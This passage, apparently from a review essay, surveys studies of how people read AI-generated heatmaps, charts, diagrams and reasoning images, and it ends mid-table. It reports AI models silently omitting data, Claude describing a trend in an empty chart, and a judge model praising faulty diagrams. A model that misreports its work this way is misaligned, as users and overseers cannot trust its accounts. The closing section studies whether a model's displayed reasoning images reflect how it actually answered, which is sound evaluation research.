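The trial's result for the standard model also fits more recent evidence suggesting that heatmaps add little to the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but the further gain was not significant.

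### Mistakes in photographs and mistakes in sentences

In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond when an AI's explanation is wrong. They asked 136 people to name the bird species in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. About half the participants got a written description of the bird's features. The rest got the three photographs that the system had found most similar, which, unlike a heatmap, don't mark anything on the original image.

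The AI's answer and its explanation were each wrong half the time, and all four combinations of right and wrong occurred. A wrong description contained a factual error, such as a grey head on a Cerulean Warbler. A wrong set of photographs included at least two birds that were not the species the AI had named.

When experienced birders named a bird correctly and then saw the AI get it wrong, they kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time if the photographs didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29 per cent of the time when the photographs matched it. The difference between correct and incorrect descriptions was much smaller, at 9 points, and in the opposite direction.

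Beginners showed the same pattern when the AI was right and their first answer had been wrong. They switched to the AI's answer 26 percentage points more often with correct photographs than with incorrect ones, but only 3 percentage points more often with correct descriptions than with incorrect ones.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that example photographs can be more deceptive than text. Their results also mean that people noticed wrong photographs but largely missed wrong text. Noticing the errors turned people away from the AI's answer, which hurt them when the AI was right and helped them when it was wrong. The comparison wasn't quite fair to text, though, because three photographs of three different species are much easier to spot than one wrong colour in a sentence. Neither format led to significantly better identifications overall.

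As in the X-ray study, the correctness of a written explanation influenced people less than the correctness of a visual one.

### Adding a chatbot's commentary

Current AI models can write an explanation of a finished heatmap or chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested such explanations with 128 people without specialist training, recruited in August 2026. Participants saw seven visualisations of how an AI system reached its predictions, once alone and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol. After each one, they rated from 1 to 5 their agreement that they understood how the system worked and that they trusted its prediction.

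With the text, average self-rated understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The experiment did not test whether anyone read a picture correctly. It also did not vary whether the AI's predictions or the text were right, so it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Most of the rise in trust went along with the rise in perceived understanding, as one would expect whether the text improved people's understanding or only made them feel that they understood.

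Only one of the seven visualisations was a heatmap over a photograph, in this case of a circuit board with a suspected fault. It produced the largest rise in perceived understanding, 0.53 points. Its text also cited an earlier study in which such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. A reader could trust the prediction more because of that result, without having looked at the board.

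Participants spent only about 5 per cent longer on the pages with text, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, even though the circuit board's text alone ran to six short sections. They either skimmed the text or spent less time on the picture, and neither is encouraging for someone who has to check one against the other.

### Which words to add

One view is that words make pictures less ambiguous. Kaufman and Kirsh describe how this could work, and the best evidence that it sometimes does is the advantage of showing heatmap and text together in the X-ray study. If the text describes a shadow at the base of the left lung but the heatmap is red at the top of the right one, a doctor has a reason to doubt the system that neither explanation would give alone. The ratings collected by Truss and colleagues are only weak evidence for this view, because people can feel informed without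 reading correctly.

The opposing view is that fluent text gives people another thing to believe wrongly. Kayser's doctors relied too much on text, and the birders responded only weakly to errors in the descriptions, which both support this view. It has the better evidence when text is shown alone. It is less convincing as an objection to text shown beside a picture that readers can use to check the text's claims.

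The content of the text probably matters too. Part of the circuit-board text explained the color code, in which yellow marked regions that strongly influenced the model's assessment. A developer can check that explanation once, and it will hold for every heatmap the system produces. The text also told participants which part of the board to inspect and what might be wrong with it. This advice interprets a single heatmap, and the model could get it wrong each time. None of these experiments tested the two kinds of sentence separately.

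Adding an explanation of the heatmap's colour code would be safer, but it wouldn't have been enough in Jabbour's trial, where clinicians also had to realise that the bones indicated the patient's age.

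## Charts made by a chatbot and read by novices

A heatmap needs a key because few people know in advance what its colours mean. The conventions for charts are much more settled, and most adults learnt at school that a higher point means a larger number. If people misread heatmaps only because they don't know the colour code, they should have little trouble with charts.

Novices have some difficulty even with well-made charts. In *Measuring and predicting variation in the difficulty of questions about data visualizations*, Verma and Fan (2025) analysed answers from 426 US adults to questions from five established tests. On a widely used test of ordinary charts, people were right 64 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had screened out anyone who failed some school-level warm-up questions. But when two questions differed only in whether the numbers appeared in a chart or a table,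 scores did not differ overall. Some of the difficulty may therefore lie in reasoning about numbers in any form.

### Sixty conversations with ChatGPT

*Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied people who ask a chatbot for a chart and then have to interpret it, whereas the earlier tests used charts from researchers. The 20 participants were aged 18 to 30 and mostly students. They had no training in data analysis or design and no experience with charting tools, including Excel. Half worked with data about films and half with data about cars. Each did three tasks in ChatGPT, such as showing a film investor which genres tend to perform better, and wrote three to five insights after each task.

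The 60 sessions produced 178 charts. Three researchers with experience in visualisation design examined them and discussed each case until they agreed. They judged 22 charts unusable, mostly because of coding errors or severe clutter, and another 20 less usable, mainly because of unsuitable axes or colours. The charts had 1.89 design flaws on average. The most common were missing units (70 cases), labels that didn't suit the data, such as sums of money in scientific notation (68), and truncated axes, which typically start above zero and so exaggerate differences (50).

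Participants wrote down 11 factually wrong insights, none of them copied from ChatGPT. Ten came from charts that the researchers had marked as flawed or cluttered, and poor design may well have caused some of the mistakes. But the charts averaged nearly two flaws each, so many of the charts that people read correctly must have been flawed too.

The eleven wrong insights were also a small share of the total, about 4 to 6 per cent if participants wrote the 180 to 300 insights that the instructions asked for. The study had no control group and no charts made by people for comparison, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made errors more or less likely. Without ChatGPT, people who have never used Excel might have had no chart.

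### The same films, opposite trends

Counting factual errors can miss a more serious problem. Two participants received almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings over time, but the trends ran in opposite directions because ChatGPT had plotted yearly means in one chart and yearly totals in the other.

These invented numbers show how that can happen:

| Year | Films in the data | Total budget ($ million) | Mean budget ($ million) |
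|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| 2005 | 20 | 500 | 25 |
| 2010 | 40 | 800 | 20 |

A line through the total costs rises, while a line through the mean costs falls. Both are correct, because the average film became cheaper but the data include four times as many films in 2010 as in 2000. An investor who wants to know what a typical film costs needs the mean. The total measures combined spending, and it also depends on how many films the person who compiled the data happened to include.

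Although both lines accurately plot what ChatGPT calculated, someone can read every point correctly and still be misled about which quantity the line shows. The height of a line shows how large a quantity is, but only words can identify which quantity it is, and the label "Budget" is too vague because it would fit both charts.

*Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) calls this kind of chart a mirage, because it seems to support a message that a closer look at the chart, the data or the analysis would undermine. One of its examples uses real figures for countries' energy use. The world total drops sharply in 2012, as if countries had started saving energy, but the data for that year cover far fewer countries. Switching to the mean makes energy use appear to rise sharply instead, because the only countries left are members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich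 countries that use more energy than average. Labelling the axis "mean" would not have revealed this, because the viewer also needed to know which countries were missing.

Some people know that a chart shows averages but still misunderstand them. *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics* cites research in which one in five people mistook the end of a bar, which marked the average, for the highest value in the data.

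### Which statements a viewer can check

ChatGPT could have explained its calculations in the text that came with the charts. Lee and colleagues analysed that text using a four-level scheme from *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (Lundgard and Satyanarayan, 2021). Lundgard and Satyanarayan had refined the scheme by sorting 2,147 sentences about 50 charts. The examples below describe the invented film data.

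| Level | Subject of the statement | Example | ChatGPT charts with such a statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the chart is built | "The vertical axis shows the mean budget." | 117 (66%) |
| 2 | Statistics and comparisons | "The mean was highest in 2000." | 9 (5%) |
| 3 | Patterns that a viewer perceives | "Budgets dropped sharply." | 53 (30%) |
| 4 | Knowledge from outside the data | "Cheaper cameras brought costs down." | 36 (20%) |

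A viewer can check the first two kinds of statement against the chart. The third kind involves judgement, since people may disagree about whether a fall from 30 to 20 is sharp. Checking the fourth requires another source. For example, ChatGPT attributed changes in cars' fuel efficiency to the oil crisis and emission rules, which may be right, but a viewer can't confirm it from a line showing fuel efficiency.

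Lee and colleagues slightly overstate what viewers can check when they say that statements at levels 1 and 2 can be verified directly from the chart. A viewer who checks "The highest point is in 2010" against the line showing total budgets will find that it matches, but may still believe that films were at their most expensive in 2010. Checking how the line was calculated requires the data. A level 1 statement could at least have made clear that the line showed totals, but a third of ChatGPT's charts came without one.

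### Confident and rarely checking

In 60 sessions, participants tried to verify the data only three times, for instance by asking ChatGPT how it had combined the values. Their average confidence was 3.73 out of 5. In interviews, many said they trusted ChatGPT because it did what they asked or because the charts looked clear. One participant who praised the charts' clarity had received charts with an average of 2.4 design flaws. A viewer who expects a mean also can't tell from a line's clarity that it shows a total.

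Noticing a problem often didn't lead to a better chart. Eleven of the 16 attempts to remove clutter failed, and one participant said that a single requested adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart". ChatGPT identified none of the 42 unusable or less usable charts as faulty. It suggested an improvement for 30 of them, but presented it as optional.

Taking more control did not reliably improve the charts. In 37 sessions, participants specified the chart's design or questioned the output, and in the other 23 they left those decisions to ChatGPT. The two groups of charts had similar rates of design flaws. All the unusable charts came from the 37 sessions, in which participants sometimes asked for designs that couldn't work and ChatGPT followed the request anyway. But ChatGPT's choice of analysis was inconsistent more than twice as often in the 23 sessions as in the 37.

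### The same requests to Gemini and Claude

Lee and colleagues also gave the 60 opening prompts to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the default models at the time. No novices took part, so this comparison covers only the models' first responses.

| In response to the 60 opening prompts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design flaws per chart | 2.47 | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| Unusable charts | 4 | 0 | 0 |
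| Level 1 statements (how the chart is built) | 41 | 36 | 2 |
| Level 2 statements (statistics) | 6 | 56 | 46 |
| Level 3 statements (perceived patterns) | 21 | 55 | 45 |
| Level 4 statements (outside knowledge) | 18 | 21 | 26 |
| Justifications for a choice of analysis or design | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Interpretations that the chart couldn't support | 12 | 4 | 13 |

Gemini did best on most of these measures, although it left some film genres out of an analysis without justifying the choice. Claude's charts had fewer than half as many flaws as ChatGPT's, but Claude almost never explained how it built them and often left out data without saying so. Some omissions were probably sensible, such as dropping cars listed with zero horsepower, but a viewer who doesn't know about them can't judge whether the remaining points show a real trend.

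Claude also described a "strong downward slope" in an empty chart that had failed to load. Most people would spot that mistake at once, but they probably wouldn't notice if a tidy chart were missing a tenth of its points.

Newer models may behave differently. But Claude's results show that a model can get better at drawing charts without becoming open about the data behind them, so a developer who removed every visible flaw would still have to make the model disclose its choices.

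### When the clue is on the page

*CALVI* (Ge, Cui and Kay, 2023) provides the best evidence of how well people in general read misleading charts. Each of its 497 participants answered questions about 15 misleading charts and 15 well-formed ones, most of which were versions of misleading charts with the trick removed. Participants correctly answered 80 per cent of the questions about well-formed charts and 39 per cent of those about misleading ones.

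One of the misleading charts shows a country's income per person as a line. The labels on the vertical axis are evenly spaced but go up in steps of $10,000 at the bottom and only $1,000 to $3,000 higher up, so a rise of about $20,000 looks smaller than a later rise of about $6,000. People can get the answer right by reading the labels, but they get it wrong if they rely on the usual convention that equal distances stand for equal amounts.

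Familiar chart conventions can also protect people from misleading text. Another chart showed a rising line under a title describing a decrease. When asked about the trend, 134 of 141 people answered according to the line, and most of them hadn't noticed the conflict. Someone looking at a heatmap with a false caption is less likely to have their own reading of it to rely on.

Truncated axes were common in ChatGPT's charts. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found that 83.5 per cent of participants across five studies saw differences between bars as larger when the axis was truncated, and that the effect persisted after people were taught about it.

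The evidence on line charts is more mixed. For *Misleading graphs in context* (2022), Driessen, Vos and colleagues showed 247 people a chart of a fictional bird's growing population with either a full or a truncated axis. Participants also read that the bird was either endangered or harmful to its new habitat. The story changed their opinion of the trend by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, while the axis made little difference. Driessen and colleagues conclude that people may be less susceptible to misleading charts than experts had thought.

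That seems right about opinions but not about quantities. The true increase was about 16 per cent. On average, the two groups that saw the full axis estimated it at 17 and 22 per cent, and the two that saw the truncated axis estimated it at 28 and 29 per cent. The difference is statistically significant in a simple analysis but not in a model that includes people's skill at reading graphs. That model lets the effect of the axis vary with skill, so its main figure for the axis is the effect on someone with a skill score of zero, which is a poor guide to the effect on the typical participant.

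In all these experiments, a careful viewer could have found the problem by looking at the chart. Ge and colleagues excluded faults that people can't detect visually, so even the score of 39 per cent comes from charts with a visible clue. An undisclosed choice between a mean and a total may leave no visible clue.

Asking a second AI system to inspect the picture would not solve this. In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) tested 16 models on 2,336 social media posts about COVID-19, half of which contained misleading charts. The models showed a basic ability to identify misleading elements, but it depended on how the request was worded. A model given only the finished line has no more access to the calculation than a person does. Lee and colleagues recommend that chatbots state important choices next to the part of the chart they affect, and show summary figures from a separate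 calculation on the original data. They haven't tested whether novices would read these notes or figures.

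## AI-generated scientific diagrams and infographics

A chart's axes usually show what a higher point means, but most scientific diagrams have no axes. They consist of boxes, lines, arrows and small drawings, and an arrow that means "turns into" in one diagram may mean "causes" in the next. An AI system can get a symbol wrong without making the diagram look wrong, and someone who reads the symbol correctly will then learn something false.

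### What an arrow adds

A drawing of a bicycle pump can show its handle, piston, cylinder and valve. Adding a few arrows can show that pushing the handle drives the piston down and forces air out through the valve. Heiser and Tversky tested whether people read arrows this way in *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams*. In one experiment, people described a mechanical system's parts and how they fitted together when its diagram had no arrows, and what the system did when the diagram had arrows. In another, people sketched a system from a written description, and added arrows unprompted when the description explained how the system worked.

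So the people drawing and the people reading shared a convention that nobody had taught them for the experiment. Participants in Huey and colleagues' study seem to have used it too when they drew explanations of machines.

Heiser and Tversky's earlier paper, *Diagrams and Descriptions in Acquiring Complex Systems*, compared text and diagrams of a bicycle pump, a car brake and a pulley system. People found it easier to infer a system's structure from its function than the reverse. A diagram without arrows therefore leaves readers with the harder task of inferring function from structure. A diagram with wrong arrows may be worse, because readers may not realise that they still need to work out the function.

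In a diagram of a machine, an arrow usually means movement, but even that can be unclear. On a flat page, an arrow pointing upwards can mean "lift" or "push away from you". In biology, an arrow can also mean that one molecule turns into another, that it activates another, that time passes, or that a label belongs to a part. Tversky, Zacks and colleagues (2000) found in *Lines, Blobs, Crosses, and Arrows* that people interpreted such simple figures appropriately even though their meaning changed with the context. That is reassuring for readers who know the context, but a student learning about a process for the first time may have only the diagram to go on.

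### A brake drawn as an accelerator

In biologists' diagrams, the tip of a line often shows what the line means. A pointed tip means that one thing activates another, while a short crossbar means that it inhibits the other. Chen (2026), in *Can AI Draw Science?*, gives the example "PTEN inhibits PIP3". PIP3 is a molecule that helps pass on signals for a cell to grow, and PTEN is an enzyme that removes it, so PTEN limits growth.

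Suppose an image generator draws an arrow, which means activation, where the diagram should show PTEN inhibiting growth. A student who knows the convention will conclude that PTEN promotes growth and predict that cells without PTEN grow more slowly. They actually tend to grow faster, which is why the loss of PTEN contributes to many cancers. The student has read the diagram correctly, but the diagram is wrong. The error takes up a few pixels, and the spelling, layout and colours could all be perfect.

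This is one of five types of failure that Chen describes:

- Garbled text: labels that are misspelled or unreadable.
- Off-task rendering: a decorative picture with no diagram in it.
- Hallucinated entities: things that the request didn't include.
- Relation inversion: a reversed arrow, or inhibition drawn as activation.
- Convention violation: for example, a cell membrane without its usual double layer.

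Chen doesn't report how often each type of error occurred. The types probably differ a lot in how easily a reader would catch them. When Chen requested a diagram of the pathway that includes PTEN, the model Ideogram v3 returned an abstract decoration, which nobody would mistake for a pathway diagram. Qwen-Image produced a plausible layout with labels such as "mTJRC1" instead of "mTORC1", and a newcomer might not recognise the mistake. An inverted relation is harder to catch because the reader has to know the correct relation already.

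The benchmark, SciDraw-Bench, has 32 tasks, and Chen tested three systems on eight of them, with two images per task. SciDraw AI, an illustration platform that shares the benchmark's name, scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.64 for Qwen-Image and 0.57 for Ideogram v3. The platform adds its own instructions to each request, and Chen acknowledges that strong general-purpose models can match it on several types of figure.

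Chen also warns that the comparison with human ratings is unfinished, so the scores are not yet calibrated. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini, judged everything except the text. They gave exactly the same score to about half the images or fewer, depending on the criterion.

The text score has a different weakness. The benchmark counts a label as present if the number of wrong characters, divided by the label's length, is below 0.30. For "mTJRC1" the figure is 1/6, or 0.17, so it counts. For "PIP2" in place of "PIP3" it is 1/4, or 0.25, so that counts too. The score is then

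text score = 0.7 × share of labels found + 0.3 × (1 − average error in the labels found)

A diagram with nine labels whose only mistake was labeling PIP3 as PIP2 would score 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.25/9), or about 0.99. But PTEN works by turning PIP3 into PIP2, so a diagram that labels both as PIP2 can't show what PTEN does.

### Ninety per cent right, half of them wrong

An infographic combines data with titles, icons and illustrations. *IGENBENCH* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately ten image models could make one, using 600 requests based on real infographics. Each request described the design and included all the data, so the models only had to draw what it specified, without supplying any facts themselves.

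A language model turned each request into yes/no scoring questions, such as whether the title has the right wording or whether the chart shows exactly nine brands. The researchers added questions about whether all the data appeared, in the right order and with sizes in proportion. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the questions for each picture, and anything unclear counted as a failure.

Tang and colleagues report the share of questions that each model passed and the share of its infographics that passed every question. The table gives both for the three best models. The last column is a calculation of how many infographics would pass every question if mistakes fell at random.

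| Image model | Questions passed | Flawless infographics | Flawless if mistakes fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 90% | 49% | 40% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 61% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 55% | 12% | 0.5% |

The second score is much lower because an infographic must pass every question, and there were about 8.8 questions per infographic (5,259 in total). A model that passes each question independently with probability 0.9 passes all 8.8 with probability 0.9<sup>8.8</sup>, or about 0.40.

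Nano Banana Pro, a Google model, did better than that because its mistakes clustered. It failed about 0.88 questions per infographic on average, but all the failures fell in 51 per cent of the infographics, which had about 1.7 each. GPT-Image-1.5 passed fewer questions than Seedream 4.5 and still made twice as many flawless infographics. (Its results may be flattering, though. On 100 infographics published after the models' release, its share of questions passed fell from 52 to 29 per cent, while most of the other models barely changed, so it may have seen some of the originals in training.)

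Which score matters depends on whether the user will check the picture. A designer correcting a typical flawed infographic from the best model has one or two things to fix. Someone who publishes an infographic from that model without checking it has about an even chance of publishing a mistake.

Mistakes were also more common where readers are unlikely to look. Nano Banana Pro passed 98 per cent of the questions about titles and 94 per cent about decoration, but only 84 per cent about whether all the data were there and 86 per cent about whether sizes and positions matched the numbers. In one case, the model was asked for 15 circles showing the world's most visited websites and drew 16. A reader would have to count the circles and know how many there should be to notice the error.

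The true scores may be slightly lower, because Gemini sometimes misses errors and a single miss can make a flawed infographic count as error-free. When Tang and colleagues compared Gemini's answers with people's, the answers differed on about 12 per cent of the questions about sizes and proportions, mostly because Gemini had missed an error.

These results are for models released by the end of 2025, and image models have improved quickly. Nano Banana, the predecessor of Nano Banana Pro, made only 2 per cent of its infographics without a mistake. Newer models may well make far fewer mistakes.

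### Asking another model to check

If readers can't be expected to count the circles in a diagram, an AI system could check it for them. In *SCIDIAGBENCH*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well such checks match human judgement. They collected 165 diagrams from scientific papers and sorted them into 11 types, such as timelines, mechanism diagrams and experimental setups. For each of the 110 diagrams in the test set, an AI agent used the paper and the caption to produce its own version. A judge model then scored both versions without being told which was the original.

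The final score is

score = mark for the AI's diagram / (mark for the AI's diagram + mark for the original)

so 0.5 means that the judge rated them equally.

Three doctoral students also compared the originals with diagrams from the simplest agent, in which one model writes a request and Gemini 3 Pro Image (the official name of Nano Banana Pro) draws the diagram. The students gave usable verdicts on 105 pairs and preferred the original in 70 of them. But the average score from the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.496, which rates the two sets as almost exactly equal. Its high marks for the AI diagrams that people liked offset its lower marks for the rest, so an average near 0.5 doesn't mean that people like both diagrams equally.

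Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the same diagram as the students in 90 of the 105 pairs, or 86 per cent. GPT-5.4 did so in 60, or 57 per cent. A judge that always chose the original would have agreed with the students in 67 per cent of pairs.

Even Gemini's result depended on guidance from Wang and colleagues, who gave it separate criteria for each type of diagram and scoring instructions based on people's preferences in a different set of diagrams. Without either, its agreement with the students fell to 70 per cent.

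GPT-5.4 also missed defects that were plain to people. An agent called AutoFigure produced 110 diagrams, and 98 of them had severe faults such as missing characters and overlapping text. GPT-5.4 missed the faults in 52 of these, and in 39 of the 52 it described the faults as strengths and gave high marks. In the other 46 diagrams, it identified the faults but took off fewer marks than the instructions required.

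The judges' scores suggest that the diagrams' appearance is better than the accuracy of their content. The simplest agent scored 0.54 for appearance but 0.47 for accuracy. PaperBanana, the best of the four agents, scored 0.55 and 0.52. These scores measure quality relative to the original diagram, so they don't measure how many diagrams contained a false statement.

### Diagrams written as code

All the checks so far involve looking at a finished picture and deciding what is in it. A language model can instead write a diagram as code, which ordinary software turns into a picture. In Graphviz, a common language for this, the line between PTEN and PIP3 would be

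`PTEN -> PIP3 [arrowhead=tee]`

The part in brackets gives the line its crossbar. Without it, Graphviz draws a pointed arrow. A person or a simple program can find that mistake by searching the text, whereas in a pixel image someone has to recognise the shape of the tip. The labels are also text, so a spell checker can read them.

Code makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. In Logacheva, Hellas and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation*, the researchers had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, turn 25 educational texts into Graphviz diagrams. They used three methods:

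- The model received only instructions and the text.
- It also received an example of a text and the matching diagram.
- It worked from an analysis of how the parts of the text related to one another, and saw an example of such an analysis with its diagram.

This produced 150 diagrams, which the researchers rated themselves.

| | GPT-4o: instructions | GPT-4o: example | GPT-4o: analysis | o3: instructions | o3: example | o3: analysis |
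|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained a factual error | 20% | 20% | 4% | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| Departed from the source text | 68% | 52% | 48% | 60% | 36% | 28% |
| Well organised and laid out | 64% | 60% | 40% | 76% | 84% | 80% |

Sixteen diagrams contained a factual error, and 73 added something that wasn't in the text or left something out. The second number is less serious than it sounds, because a single addition or omission was enough for a diagram to be counted, and any diagram has to leave out some of a text. Each percentage covers only 25 diagrams, so one diagram is 4 per cent. The clearest result is that working from an analysis made additions and omissions less common, but the evidence that it reduced factual errors was inconclusive.

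GPT-4o's diagrams also show that neatness is a poor guide to accuracy. When the model was given only instructions, 64 per cent of its diagrams were well organised and laid out, but 68 per cent departed from the text. Both percentages were lower when an analysis was added.

Checking the diagrams and the models' analyses was slow, taking the researchers about 100 hours, or 40 minutes per diagram. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem throughout scientific work, where AI systems can often produce plausible results faster than they can show that those results are correct.

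Logacheva and colleagues therefore automated part of the checking for 600 more diagrams by newer models, including the GPT-5.6 family. One model extracted the text from each diagram's code, following the connections between boxes, and another compared that text with the source. Average scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 out of 1, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. For diagrams made from an analysis, however, the second model compared the extracted text with text from that analysis, so the check could have missed distortions the analysis had introduced. The researchers found that the text from the analysis was usually very similar to the source.

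The researchers also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rate the organisation and layout of the finished pictures. It rated them too highly and was unreliable at picking out the poor diagrams. Checking the code can't replace checking the picture, because correct code may still produce crossed lines or a label hidden behind a box. Someone has to read the text to check what the diagram claims, and look at the picture to check that it is readable.

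Code is also poorly suited to drawing a cell or a piece of laboratory equipment. AutoFigure, whose diagrams had many severe faults, first describes each picture in SVG, a text format for shapes. It scored only 0.20 in Wang and colleagues' comparison, and they suspect that this was partly because of the format. Code seems the safer choice for a flowchart or a signalling pathway, where the connections matter more than the drawing.

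### A map that its audience could check

These benchmarks measure whether a diagram is correct or how it compares with one made by a person, but not whether readers notice its errors. Tang and colleagues, for example, leave it to future user studies to test whether an infographic gets its message across.

A reversed arrow among twenty correct ones may be as easy to miss as the errors in Spitzer and colleagues' written descriptions of birds.

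In July 2026, an audience noticed errors in a US State Department map of Africa. Reuters' *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference* (2026) reports that the department showed the map during a presentation about its health agreements at the AIDS 2026 conference in Rio de Janeiro. The map showed Nigeria, which has a coast, as a landlocked country in the Sahara. It put Mozambique in the Horn of Africa instead of the south-east, and Ivory Coast on the wrong side of the continent. CNN's *State Department says it made ‘an unfortunate error’ when it mislabeled countries* (2026) adds that the map named six countries and that the lines from the names led to the wrong places.

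Reuters found a watermark in the image indicating that it was made with OpenAI's tools. The watermark doesn't show whether the tool or a person misplaced the names. The State Department took responsibility and said a team member had hastily changed the slides before the event.

Attendees took screenshots, and one post about the map received some 40,000 views. They were unusually well placed to spot the problem because the session was about health programmes in Africa. IBTimes UK's *Trump Staff Cuts Blamed After Watermarked OpenAI Map Mislabels Africa* (2026) reports that a senior Nigerian official was an invited guest. Many people there could compare the map with one they remembered, but far fewer readers could check a ranking of websites or the line between PTEN and PIP3 from memory.

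## Images a model makes while it reasons

Many AI models make images while working toward an answer, as well as finished products such as a map on a conference slide. An observer can easily mistake these intermediate images for the reasoning itself.

Suppose someone asks a model what colour the flag is on the furthest boat in a photograph of a harbour. The model may write the coordinates of a rectangle around the boat. A program then crops the photograph to that rectangle, enlarges the result and adds it to the model's input. For a geometry problem, the model may write an instruction to draw a line between two points, which a drawing program or image editor carries out. Some models generate the new image themselves, starting from random noise and refining it over several dozen steps.

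An accurate crop can still mislead people about how a model reached its answer. Suppose a model crops a photograph to show a blue flag, then answers "blue". It still has the whole photograph, and it may have settled on "blue" before it requested the crop. An observer will naturally conclude that the model read the colour off the crop. This kind of inference is more tempting here than with a comic in which a chatbot depicts itself, because the crop appears in the middle of the work.

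### Swapping in a wrong image

Researchers can test whether a model uses an image by replacing it with a wrong one. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't using the image. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four models with 1,200 problems, 100 in each of 12 categories. The problems included geometry and chemistry diagrams, 3D scenes full of objects, and photographs of robots at work. The researchers had removed any problem that a model could usually solve from a written description of the picture.

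Each model attempted every problem under four conditions:

- Text only: the model reasoned in words about the original picture.
- Planned: it also wrote drawing instructions, such as "highlight the bus", but no program carried them out.
- Drawn: an image editor carried out the instructions and returned the result.
- Wrong: the editor returned a natural-looking image in which it had altered something that mattered to the problem. Nobody told the model.

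| Model | Text only | Planned | Drawn | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| GPT-o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

GPT-o3 was the only model that scored highest with drawn images, 0.3 points above its own score with text alone. GPT-5.5 scored lower with its images than without them, and only slightly lower still when the images were wrong.

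Results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. In scenes that required several steps of spatial reasoning, GPT-o3 scored 59 per cent with drawn images and 35 per cent with wrong ones, so it was clearly using them. In geometry, GPT-5.5 scored 46 per cent with drawn images and 55 per cent with wrong ones. That gap of nine problems in 100 could be chance, but there is no sign that the correct drawings helped. With text alone, GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent of the same problems.

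The images can't explain the whole 35-point loss, because GPT-5.5 had already dropped to 60 per cent in the planned condition, where it saw no new images. The instructions also differed, since the text-only prompt asked for a complete solution and the others asked for one step at a time. The fairest comparison is between the drawn and wrong conditions, which used the same prompt.

Averaged over the four models, wrong images lowered accuracy on 3D scenes from 63.6 to 50.0 per cent. They made almost no difference on flat diagrams and puzzles (43.0 against 42.9 per cent) or real-world scenes (38.8 against 38.4). The models depended on the images in 3D scenes even though correct images brought no real gain over text alone, which scored 63.4 per cent.

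### How wrong were the wrong images?

An unchanged score is weak evidence that a model ignored the image if the editor failed to spoil it. When people checked 120 of the wrong images against five criteria, such as whether the change could affect the answer, only 68 met all five. On those problems, the models got 29 right with drawn images and 23 with wrong ones. That drop is larger than in the full test, but it is only six problems. A model might also notice that an image is wrong and go back to the original, so its answer would stay the same even though it had looked at the wrong image.

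Accuracy can also stay level while the answers change. The share of answers that changed when the images were wrong ranged from 33 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 54 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B. These figures are hard to interpret, because a model may answer an open-ended question differently when asked again, and none of the four conditions measured this by simply repeating the question.

### Scoring the plan, the drawing and its use

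Yan and colleagues also examined where the process failed. They had another model, GPT-5.4, read all 4,800 transcripts from the drawn condition, choose the most important drawing step in each, and score that step 0, 0.5 or 1 on three questions.

| Question | Range of average scores across the four models |
|---|---|
| Did the instruction target something relevant? | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Did the image carry out the instruction correctly? | 0.59 to 0.63 |
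| Did the later reasoning use what the image showed? | 0.69 to 0.87 |

The edits the models requested were nearly always sensible, but the image editor often made them incorrectly. In one 3D scene, for example, it marked the wrong object. As a result, many of the supposedly correct images contained mistakes, which narrows the gap between the drawn and wrong conditions and may partly explain the odd geometry result.

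Two people reviewed GPT-5.4's scores for 240 transcripts and found 93 to 97 per cent of them at least partly reasonable, depending on the question. The reviewers could see the model's scores and explanations, which probably encouraged them to agree. They also differed in strictness, with one rating 84 per cent of the scores for correct drawing fully reasonable and the other 57 per cent.

The third score is the most interesting for an observer because it comes from reading a transcript and judging whether the model seems to be using the image. In 3D scenes, this judgement helped predict how much the image mattered. Wrong images lowered accuracy by 15.5 points where GPT-5.4 had given full marks for use, and by 3.5 points where it had given zero. In real-world scenes, a transcript can look as though the image mattered even when replacing the image does no measurable harm. GPT-5.4 gave full marks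 to 1,168 of 1,600 of these transcripts, and on those problems the models did 0.7 points better with wrong images.

### Crops of the wrong place

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with crops in an earlier study, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*. They tested two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on V\* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large photographs. They replaced each crop with one from a different part of the photograph and, separately, inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning.

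| Change to the reasoning | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
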